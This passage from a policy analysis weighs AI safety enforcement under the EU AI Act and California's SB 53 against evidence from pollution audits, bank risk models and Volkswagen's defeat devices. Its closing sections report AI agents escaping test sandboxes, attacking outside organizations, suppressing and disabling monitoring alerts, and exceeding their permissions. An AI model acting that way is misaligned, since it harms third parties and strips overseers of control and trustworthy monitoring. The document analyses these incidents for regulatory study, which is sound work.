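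The EU AI Act gives the European Commission considerable power over a model but little over the company that made it. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to take measures to comply with its obligations, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about one. It can also ask the provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

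| What a regulator might want | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the developer do what it failed to do | The Commission can request it and fine a provider that refuses | No power to order it; the attorney general can seek a fine |
| Find the cause of an incident | Companies that sign the Code promise a root-cause analysis | The incident report need not explain the cause |
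| Take a model off the market | The Commission can request it and fine a provider that refuses | No such power |
| Change pay or decision rights | Signatories promise suitable incentives for safety staff | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |
| Change the company's ownership or limit its size | No express power | No such power |

The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures to address them", but it does not use ISO's distinction, so a measure that only repairs the damage could qualify. Companies that sign the more demanding Code of Practice promise to report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Their reports must include a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed.

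That analysis is mainly technical. If Alder's model helped someone make a weapon, the report would have to explain how the user got past the safeguards. It might not reveal that Alder had skipped a test to launch before Birch. And if Alder skipped the test but nobody was harmed, there would be no serious incident to analyze.

The Code's provisions on risk culture suggest that companies give the staff who assess and reduce systemic risks enough independence, and set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. This is the closest either set of rules comes to the Justice Department's questions about pay. But the Code leaves the details to each company, and its wording covers the staff who work on these risks, not the sales executive who may well be the one to move a launch date.

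The Commission might be able to obtain more through negotiation. Before requesting measures, it can open a dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. Alder could offer to give its safety team a veto over releases. It is less clear whether the Commission could insist on this if Alder refused, because Article 93 covers measures to reduce a risk but doesn't specify whether they can extend to a company's internal organization.

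Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can ask a court to fine a developer, but the Act does not authorize an order to run a skipped test, investigate why it was skipped or withdraw the model. A developer's report of a critical safety incident must include the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies as one. It does not have to explain why the incident happened or how the developer will prevent another. From 2028, Illinois will come closer to requiring a root-cause analysis, because auditors will have to explain why a developer deviated from its framework.

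California can also use laws other than SB 53, and is seeking court-ordered changes at OpenAI under one of them. A developer can also take on further obligations under SB 53, because its framework must describe the internal governance that ensures it carries out its safety processes. If Alder wrote in its framework that no manager could overrule the safety team on a launch date, overruling the team would be a violation. But the state cannot make Alder write that promise or stop Alder from later removing it.

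The European Commission's power to withdraw a model weakens the incentive to violate the rules more when the Commission acts quickly. Alder would lose nearly all of its three-week head start if the Commission acted two days after launch. If the Commission needed six months to evaluate the model and negotiate, Alder would keep the whole head start and might already have replaced the model with a newer one.

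## What happened in other industries when firms met the rules?

Regulators have enforced rules in older industries long enough for researchers to compare what firms reported with what they actually did. In a few cases, researchers or officials also changed the incentives of some firms but not others, which nobody has yet done with AI developers.

### Auditors hired by the factories they audit

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

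The system looked strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. A factory that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator. The experiment covered all 473 factories that needed an audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. About half, chosen at random, got a new audit system, and the rest kept the old one.

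To check the old system, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, without warning. Auditors had reported that 93% of the factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Many auditors had probably measured very little, since factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it slightly below the limit, because a much lower one might look suspicious.

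The new system changed the auditors' incentives in four ways. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee high enough to cover the work. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned at random, paid centrally and checked |
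|---|---|---|
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that engineers found in that range | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution at factories it was assigned to than at factories that had hired it, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system.

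About six months after the last audit, the factories' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. On one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per liter, compared with a legal limit of 30. The reduction was mainly in wastewater and at the dirtiest factories.

Yet the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. An official who counted only compliant readings would have concluded that the reform had barely worked. Compliance changed little because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely. For violations less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Honest audits raised the chance of detection (p in the formula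 for the incentive to violate) for every factory, but the penalty (F) was large only for the worst polluters, and those were the ones that cleaned up.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. The estimate for pollution depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Collusion between auditors and the engineers checking them may also take longer than two years to develop.

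The regulator in Gujarat was also willing to punish factories, and had cut off utilities to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. Honest audit reports would probably change firms' behavior less where the largest fine is small compared with the gain from a violation, as it may be in California. Firms commonly hire their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest, and Illinois will have AI developers do the same.

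### Twice as many inspections

At about the same time, the same researchers tested in Gujarat whether inspecting factories more often would improve compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the regulator doubled its inspection rate at a random set of factories, choosing at random which of them got each extra visit, and that compliance rose only slightly.

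The program succeeded by the usual measures of a regulator's work, which are inspections and citations. An earlier version of the paper, from 2014, reports that these factories were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the standard.

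Inspectors already had some idea which factories polluted most. When they chose where to go, they visited half of the factories less than once a year, while a factory they expected to be among the dirtiest might get ten visits. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That estimate comes from an economic model fitted to the data, so it is less certain than the experimental result. The regulator's information was still poor, and the model suggests that better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

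Extra inspections therefore raise the expected fine only if they reach firms that the regulator would punish. In AI, an official could read twice as many safety documents and still not learn that a developer had skipped a test.

Random inspections worked better in California. In a 2012 study of dangerous workplaces there, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found that injury rates fell by about 9% after random safety inspections. Employers save money when fewer workers get hurt, while a textile factory saves nothing when the river downstream is cleaner, and this difference may be part of the reason.

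### Banks that write their own risk models

Bank regulation is the closest match to laws that let AI developers write their own safety frameworks. Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, so that losses fall on the owners before depositors. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital. Until 2007, a German bank's capital requirement depended on broad categories of loan. An international agreement called Basel II then let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank must hold.

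Supervisors had to approve each model. A bank had to show it had used the model internally for at least three years, and had to check the model's accuracy every year afterward. Developers' frameworks get much less oversight under SB 53, which doesn't require an official to approve them.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) examined loans of at least €1.5 million in the German central bank's credit register from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new approach, but these included the largest banks. Each moved its loans to the new approach in stages, as supervisors approved its models. During the transition, each bank therefore had some loans whose risk estimates affected its capital requirement and others whose estimates did not.

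Where banks' estimates of default rates had no effect on the capital they had to hold, the estimates averaged 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of borrowers actually defaulted each year. Where a lower estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold, the estimates averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of borrowers defaulted. When several banks lent to the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

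The bias was greatest for borrowers who already looked safe, where the Basel formula lets a bank save the most capital by lowering its estimates. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default, and 0.53% did. The banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, but would have needed €6.10 with accurate estimates. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower risk for the same borrower than banks with plenty. Behn and colleagues roughly calculate that accurate estimates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured lending under the new approach, an increase of 76%.

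The banks may well have known that the loans they reported as safer were riskier than the others, since they charged an average of 8.8% interest on them and 7.9% on the rest. But the researchers could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample.

The low risk estimates could also have a more innocent explanation. If five banks assess a company honestly and one bank's model happens to be too optimistic, that bank will tend to offer the best terms and win the loan. The loans that banks make will therefore have risk estimates that are too low even if nobody cheats. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out and do not accuse the banks of fraud. The order in which loans moved was also not random, although comparing loans within the same bank and the same borrower makes it harder to attribute the difference to the loans themselves.

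The banks had real expertise, and their approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. The models ranked the risks well but set the overall level of risk too low. This matters for AI because the main argument for letting developers write their own frameworks is that they know the most about their models. A developer could likewise correctly identify its most dangerous model and still set every threshold too high for any of its models to trigger an expensive safeguard.

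Pressure in one area can also distort reporting in another. Abbassi and Schmidt (2018) found signs that banks' incentives spilled over from one category of risk to another, and recommended that supervisors look at a bank's risks together. An AI regulator that checks only cyber risk might miss a similar spillover.

International standard-setters later agreed on minimum values for banks' estimates and a limit on how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, favor simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total loans and other assets without using its risk estimates. Such a rule is harder to manipulate, but it treats safe and risky loans alike, which was the problem Basel II was meant to solve.

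### Testing stations that compete for drivers

Competition can also affect inspectors. In many American states, drivers must have their cars' emissions tested and can choose among licensed private garages. Drivers want to pass, and the pollution mostly harms other people.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, so leniency helped them keep customers.

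Busy areas may differ from quiet ones in ways the data don't capture, since rivals were not assigned to stations at random. Evidence from Chile strengthens the case that competition is the cause. According to Barahona, Montero and Skorin's *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, misreporting there appeared as soon as a second operator entered a market. Giving each market to a single operator reduced the number of cars that passed and permanently lowered vehicle emissions, without making the service worse.

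These studies apply better to a market for AI auditors than to the market for AI models. A garage sells leniency directly, but a developer that skips a weapons test sells a model that comes out sooner, and few customers would choose that model because the test was skipped.

Emissions inspectors can be lenient without making up a result. They may stop or repeat any test they think misrepresents a car's true emissions, so an inspector who wants a car to pass can keep trying. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of results dropped sharply at the legal limit. When the state tightened the standard, more than half of the cars that should then have been at risk of failing passed immediately.

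A regulator could look for the same pattern in AI developers' benchmark scores, but a single score just inside a limit, like xAI's 49%, is weak evidence of it.

### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because the company had installed software that detected the official laboratory test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, in model years 2009 to 2016.

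Regulators could not have discovered this by repeating the official test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. In 2014 they reported that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year. In September 2015 it admitted to regulators what it had done, after they had threatened not to approve its next year's models.

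Volkswagen's software was a defeat device, which American law prohibits, so the company was not formally complying. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger sums for buying back cars and compensating owners.

The problem was less clear-cut in Europe. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new diesel cars there, when driven on the road, emitted on average about seven times the limit. Several manufacturers had reduced emissions controls in cool weather, outside the temperature range of the official test, and claimed that a legal exception for protecting the engine allowed it. The EU's highest court later read that exception narrowly. The EU added road tests from 2017.

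An AI developer could do something similar by giving testers a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells. An outsider could run the equivalent of the road test by testing the released model without telling the developer which accounts she was using. This would reveal a swapped model, but not a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared new laws, and in 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program of environmental and safety codes that began in Canada. Members had to commit to the codes, but for more than a decade the association did not require outside checks or expel companies for poor performance.

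Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies, using plants' reports of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself without explicit sanctions.

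One weakness of the comparison is that companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have faced problems that were harder to fix. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two studies published in 2013, covering 1988 to 2001. They estimated in one that the program raised members' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants, and in the other that it reduced the chance of an accident by more than two-thirds.

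If both results are right, the same voluntary program reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and kills its workers, so a manager who learns how to prevent one has a strong reason to do so. Most of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the company. The estimates rely on statistical corrections that other researchers might dispute, but the difference is what we would expect from these incentives.

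### When planning and paperwork worked

Paperwork can also change behavior when the law sets no target. By the 1990s, fourteen American states had passed laws requiring factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce pollution. These laws generally did not make factories carry out their plans. SB 53 is similar, except that developers must follow what they write.

Lori Bennear (2007) compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, before and after the laws, using data on about 31,000 plants. She found that the planning laws reduced reported releases of toxic chemicals by roughly 30%. Factories under these laws were also more likely to adopt measures that prevented pollution at its source. The effect disappeared after about six years.

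This is a serious challenge to the view that planning requirements produce only documents. A factory that records where its chemicals go may find that it is wasting expensive solvent and can save money by fixing the problem. This would also explain the six-year limit, because the cheap improvements eventually run out and the remaining ones cost more than they save.

The states that passed these laws may have differed from the others, and the factories reported their own releases. A factory had to report a chemical only if it used more than a certain amount, so it could drop out of the data by using slightly less. In a 2008 article, Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Some of the improvement in the earlier study may therefore not be real, though probably not all of it is illusory.

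Requiring firms to disclose information can also reduce violations. From the late 1990s, federal law required American water suppliers to tell their customers each year what was in the water and whether the supplier had broken any standards. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the mailing requirement reduced larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and their most serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

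Every household would now read about a violation, which raised L, the supplier's losses apart from the fine. Inspections didn't become more frequent, and the fines stayed the same. This is good evidence for transparency laws in general, but water suppliers, unlike AI developers, had no competitors to fear while they fixed their pipes, because households can't buy tap water from a rival. A water report can also compare the level of lead with a legal limit, and there is no such limit for the results of a biological weapons test.

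The planning laws and the bank rules both left the details to the company, but honest planning could save a factory money on materials, while honest estimates meant a bank needed more capital. AI safety rules probably include both kinds of task. A developer that examines its own procedures may find a misconfigured test or a weak defense against jailbreaks, which it would want to fix. It has much less reason to look for evidence that its best model is too dangerous to sell.

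### How well the comparison fits AI

The catastrophes that SB 53 covers would mostly harm outsiders, so the evidence on pollution is probably a better guide than the evidence on workplace accidents. A disaster could also bankrupt the developer, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth.

AI has far fewer companies to study. Duflo and colleagues split their factories into groups of 233 and 240, but only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks. An experiment with six developers in each group would detect only very large effects, and one unusual company could determine the result. Having so few companies does make enforcement easier. Gujarat's regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants and struggles to know which are the dirtiest, whereas an AI regulator with a few dozen good staff could get to know every large developer.

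The studies also depended on something an outsider could measure, such as milligrams of waste or defaulted loans. There is no agreed measure of how much a model raises the risk of catastrophe, and catastrophes are too rare to count instead. Suppose developers release 50 major models a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then 61%. A new law that halved the risk would raise that chance to 78%, so a decade without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the law had worked.

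Researchers could count lesser failures instead, such as successful jailbreaks or stolen data. These are worth counting, but the results from the chemical industry show that a company can improve on one kind of harm while getting worse on another.

AI also changes much faster. German supervisors wanted three years of experience with a risk model before they approved it, and by then a frontier AI model would be obsolete. The effect on planning rules is harder to predict. If the benefits of these rules fade because firms run out of cheap improvements, that might happen within months in AI. But each new model may bring new problems that are cheap to fix, so assessing every release afresh could stay useful for longer than the factories' plans did.

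The older industries could usually learn from a violation because the harm could be remedied afterward. Volkswagen bought back its cars, German banks could raise more capital, and a river can recover when a factory stops polluting it. But if someone steals a model's weights and copies them, no regulator can get every copy back. An AI regulator that waits for the kind of evidence we have on Gujarat's factories might get it only after the accident it was trying to prevent.

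## What changed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, but nobody had told them to attack another company. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

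By mid-November, no court had found that the attack broke a safety rule. The attack is still a good test of the difference between fixing a breach and changing its cause, because developers responded in several ways, some of them expensive. A response weakens the incentive to violate safety rules only if it reduces what a developer gains by moving fast or increases what the developer expects to lose.

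### What caused the attack?

The cause of the attack is still in dispute, and a company can't remove a cause it hasn't identified. Part of the cause was technical, and might have led to the same accident at a careful company with no rivals. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could test how well they hack. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, who now runs a security company, told KQED that this kind of behavior is "a really difficult problem to defend against".

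Other evidence suggests OpenAI could have done more. After the attack, the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Mission Local (2026) reports that OpenAI had also detected irregular activity in May. Neither fact explains why the company didn't act. Managers may have thought better monitoring would slow their research, or misjudged the danger.

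Outside investigators might have settled this, but OpenAI limited what they could examine. It gave METR and another AI safety research group, Redwood Research, access to information about the attack. They agreed to cover only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had repaired the failure. Their report therefore explains much more about the agents than about the company. Alder, the invented developer, traced its skipped test to a manager's bonus, but the limits on METR and Redwood kept them from looking for a cause of that kind at OpenAI.

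### Stronger controls

OpenAI notified the affected organizations, tightened controls on its agents, further isolated its test environments and spent more on stopping misbehaving agents quickly. Notifying the victims was a correction in ISO's sense, because it dealt with the consequences of the breach. The new controls are closer to corrective action, because they address at least the technical cause.

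The safeguards do not make it less attractive to run tests without them, and may make it more attractive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer could avoid some of that cost by dropping the safeguards, so an expensive safeguard raises G, the gain from a violation. The engineering work adds less to G because OpenAI would not recover what it spent by undoing it. But OpenAI says the safeguards also use a meaningful amount of computing power, which it could otherwise use for training or selling models.

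The controls also need constant improvement. On September 20, an OpenAI agent again contacted an outside service without permission during training, according to the Press Trust of India. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these results, but they suggest that it will have to spend more on controls for each new model to keep the risk from rising, so it could save more by skimping on them.

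### Training pauses

OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August. According to its own *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until August 28. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

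Anthropic had similar problems. In July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and got into three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In a late-August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

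A pause is more convincing than a promise because the company gives something up. But it doesn't change the competition between companies. If a company stops training for two weeks while a rival carries on, it is further behind when it starts again and has more reason to hurry. It loses less ground if the rival stops at about the same time, as Anthropic did with some of its work. But OpenAI and Anthropic each paused after their own incidents, and neither had any assurance that the other would pause next time.

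The August pause also didn't stop OpenAI from starting to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3, though it may have delayed the launch. The September pause had no end date, so it was potentially much more expensive.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI made a clearer commercial sacrifice in September, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to a Reuters account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

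California's fines can't explain why OpenAI held the model back, since SB 53 doesn't itself ban the release of a dangerous model and its largest fine is small compared with what a new model can earn. The decision is evidence that companies sometimes put safety ahead of the gain from moving fast, and it counts against Hermle and Leicht's prediction that companies will drop safety measures once they become inconvenient.

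How much the decision counts depends on why OpenAI made it. Few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, since it might delete their files or attack their suppliers, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to be careful. It might not have had that reason if the model's only flaw were that it could help a stranger make a weapon. OpenAI also made the decision about two months after the attack, while California's attorney general was investigating it. Another incident would have been exceptionally damaging, so L, the losses a developer expects apart from the fine, was probably much higher than usual. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. A developer with no recent scandal and an older model on the market might well have chosen differently.

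### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

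Unlike a pause, a law would bind OpenAI's competitors too. Better monitoring already burdened OpenAI, partly by causing delays. If its rivals did not have to do the same, OpenAI would be in Alder's position when Birch skips the safety work. A law could put them on equal terms, which is how regulation works as a commitment device in Laufer and colleagues' model. The request therefore suggests that OpenAI still felt competitive pressure after it had improved its controls. OpenAI may also have wanted to look responsible to regulators and investors after a damaging month.

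Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established ones, but that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI made a similar argument about costs in 2025, when it asked Governor Newsom for fewer state requirements. It wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

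Kimura's charge depends on whom the new duties would cover. If the amendments kept SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, start-ups would pay nothing, and OpenAI's main rivals could afford the monitoring. If the amendments covered every frontier developer, Kimura would have a much stronger case. OpenAI would also have an advantage over large rivals that had not yet built monitoring systems, but only until they caught up.

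The proposed monitoring would raise p, the chance that a violation is detected. But neither of OpenAI's proposals would raise the cap on fines, so a developer could still gain by breaking the law when a head start is worth more than the fine.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI and the nonprofit foundation that controls it. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development". He alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it watched such tests constantly. The state also accuses OpenAI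 of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR.

These are allegations, but they directly concern OpenAI's incentives. If Bonta is right about the culture, better isolation will prevent a repeat of this attack, but OpenAI's next failure will come from neglecting some other safeguard that slowed it down. OpenAI's admission about monitoring is consistent with this explanation, but also with an honest mistake about a new technology. To decide between the two, a court would need evidence of what managers knew and why they decided as they did, such as a rejected request for more monitoring.

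California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is OpenAI's own count, and IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each case was. A company that searches its records carefully will also find more failures than one that doesn't. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows about.

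### Why the case does not rest on SB 53

Bonta relies on two older California laws. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or many people. The front page of the complaint lists no other statutes, and IBTimes UK describes the same two claims. Neither claim is based on SB 53, though it could still enter the case indirectly, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another law to prove an "unlawful" practice.

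One likely reason is that the attack fell outside SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. On the state's reading, OpenAI therefore complied with this duty without reporting anything. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack.

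The reporting threshold can't be the whole explanation, because SB 53 also requires developers to follow their frameworks and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Bonta alleges something close to a violation of both requirements, but he may not be able to show that the policies OpenAI broke were part of the framework the law requires. He says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

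The Unfair Competition Law can also cover misleading statements that don't concern a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one. It lets a court order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

### What the lawsuit would change

California wants the court to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says it has already strengthened both. An order would still matter because OpenAI would risk further penalties if it quietly dropped the safeguards when a rival caught up. But like other conduct remedies, the order would need someone to check that OpenAI complied, and OpenAI would still save time and money by evading it.

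The state also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total will depend mostly on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would together pay $400,000, less than half the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

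The demand that OpenAI surrender its profits from the alleged misconduct targets the gain from moving fast most directly, but it would not remove the incentive if the state caught only some violations. In the market that Alder shares with Birch, Alder gains 30 by skipping its safety work and loses 10 through accidents. If the state catches half of all violations and takes back the whole gain each time, Alder expects to keep 15. After accident losses, it is still 5 better off skipping the work, so the state would need to add a fine.

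A court would also struggle to work out the profit. The agents escaped from an internal test, and OpenAI sold nothing as a direct result. Testing without enough oversight presumably sped up its research, which might have brought forward several later models by a few days each. If those models have not yet covered their costs, OpenAI could argue that it has no profits to surrender.

If a culture of growth caused the attack, the most relevant remedy would change how OpenAI pays its managers or who can stop a test. California attorney general Rob Bonta had already tried something similar. When he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), in which the trade newsletter Shopifreaks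 relays Politico's reporting. The committee did not prevent the attack, but that is only weak evidence against giving such bodies more power, because a committee that reviews models before release may have little say over how researchers test them.

California also has a financial interest in the industry. The L.A. Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. That could make the state reluctant to seek a remedy that would seriously slow either company, although Bonta still sued.

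### "Every major AI lab"

In a statement to CBS News, OpenAI replied that California seemed to be singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found, and that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. The reply has some force, because Anthropic and Meta have also found that their models got into systems without permission, so OpenAI's culture can't be the only cause. But Bonta said in September that his team was also looking very closely at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

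OpenAI's reply can also support a broader version of Bonta's argument. If companies with different managers and safety policies suffer the same kind of failure, the cause is probably something they share. They have in common a technology that is hard to control and a market in which each fears falling behind, and the reply doesn't show which matters more. Comparing how often each developer loses control of its agents with how much it spends on monitoring them would help. If the developers that spend most have far fewer failures, the others could have prevented many of theirs, and their reasons for not doing so would need explaining. If spending makes little difference, the technical explanation is more plausible.

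A case against one company can also achieve only so much when the cause is industry-wide. An order that slows only OpenAI would cause some of its customers to switch to rivals, whose only new reason to be careful would be the fear of a similar lawsuit.

Two other cases take a different approach. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofit groups in November, names OpenAI and four of its largest competitors as defendants. In the other case, Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. It filed that suit on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack.

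| | California | Nonprofit groups | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI and its foundation | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and its foundation, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman |
| Main complaint | Unsafe testing and misleading statements about it | Cyberattacks and other losses of control over agents | Harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children |
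| Legal basis | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Unfair competition | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance |
| What they ask for | Court-ordered changes, return of money, surrender of profits, $2,500 per violation from each defendant | Court-ordered changes | Court-ordered changes, damages, surrender of profits, up to $10,000 per violation |

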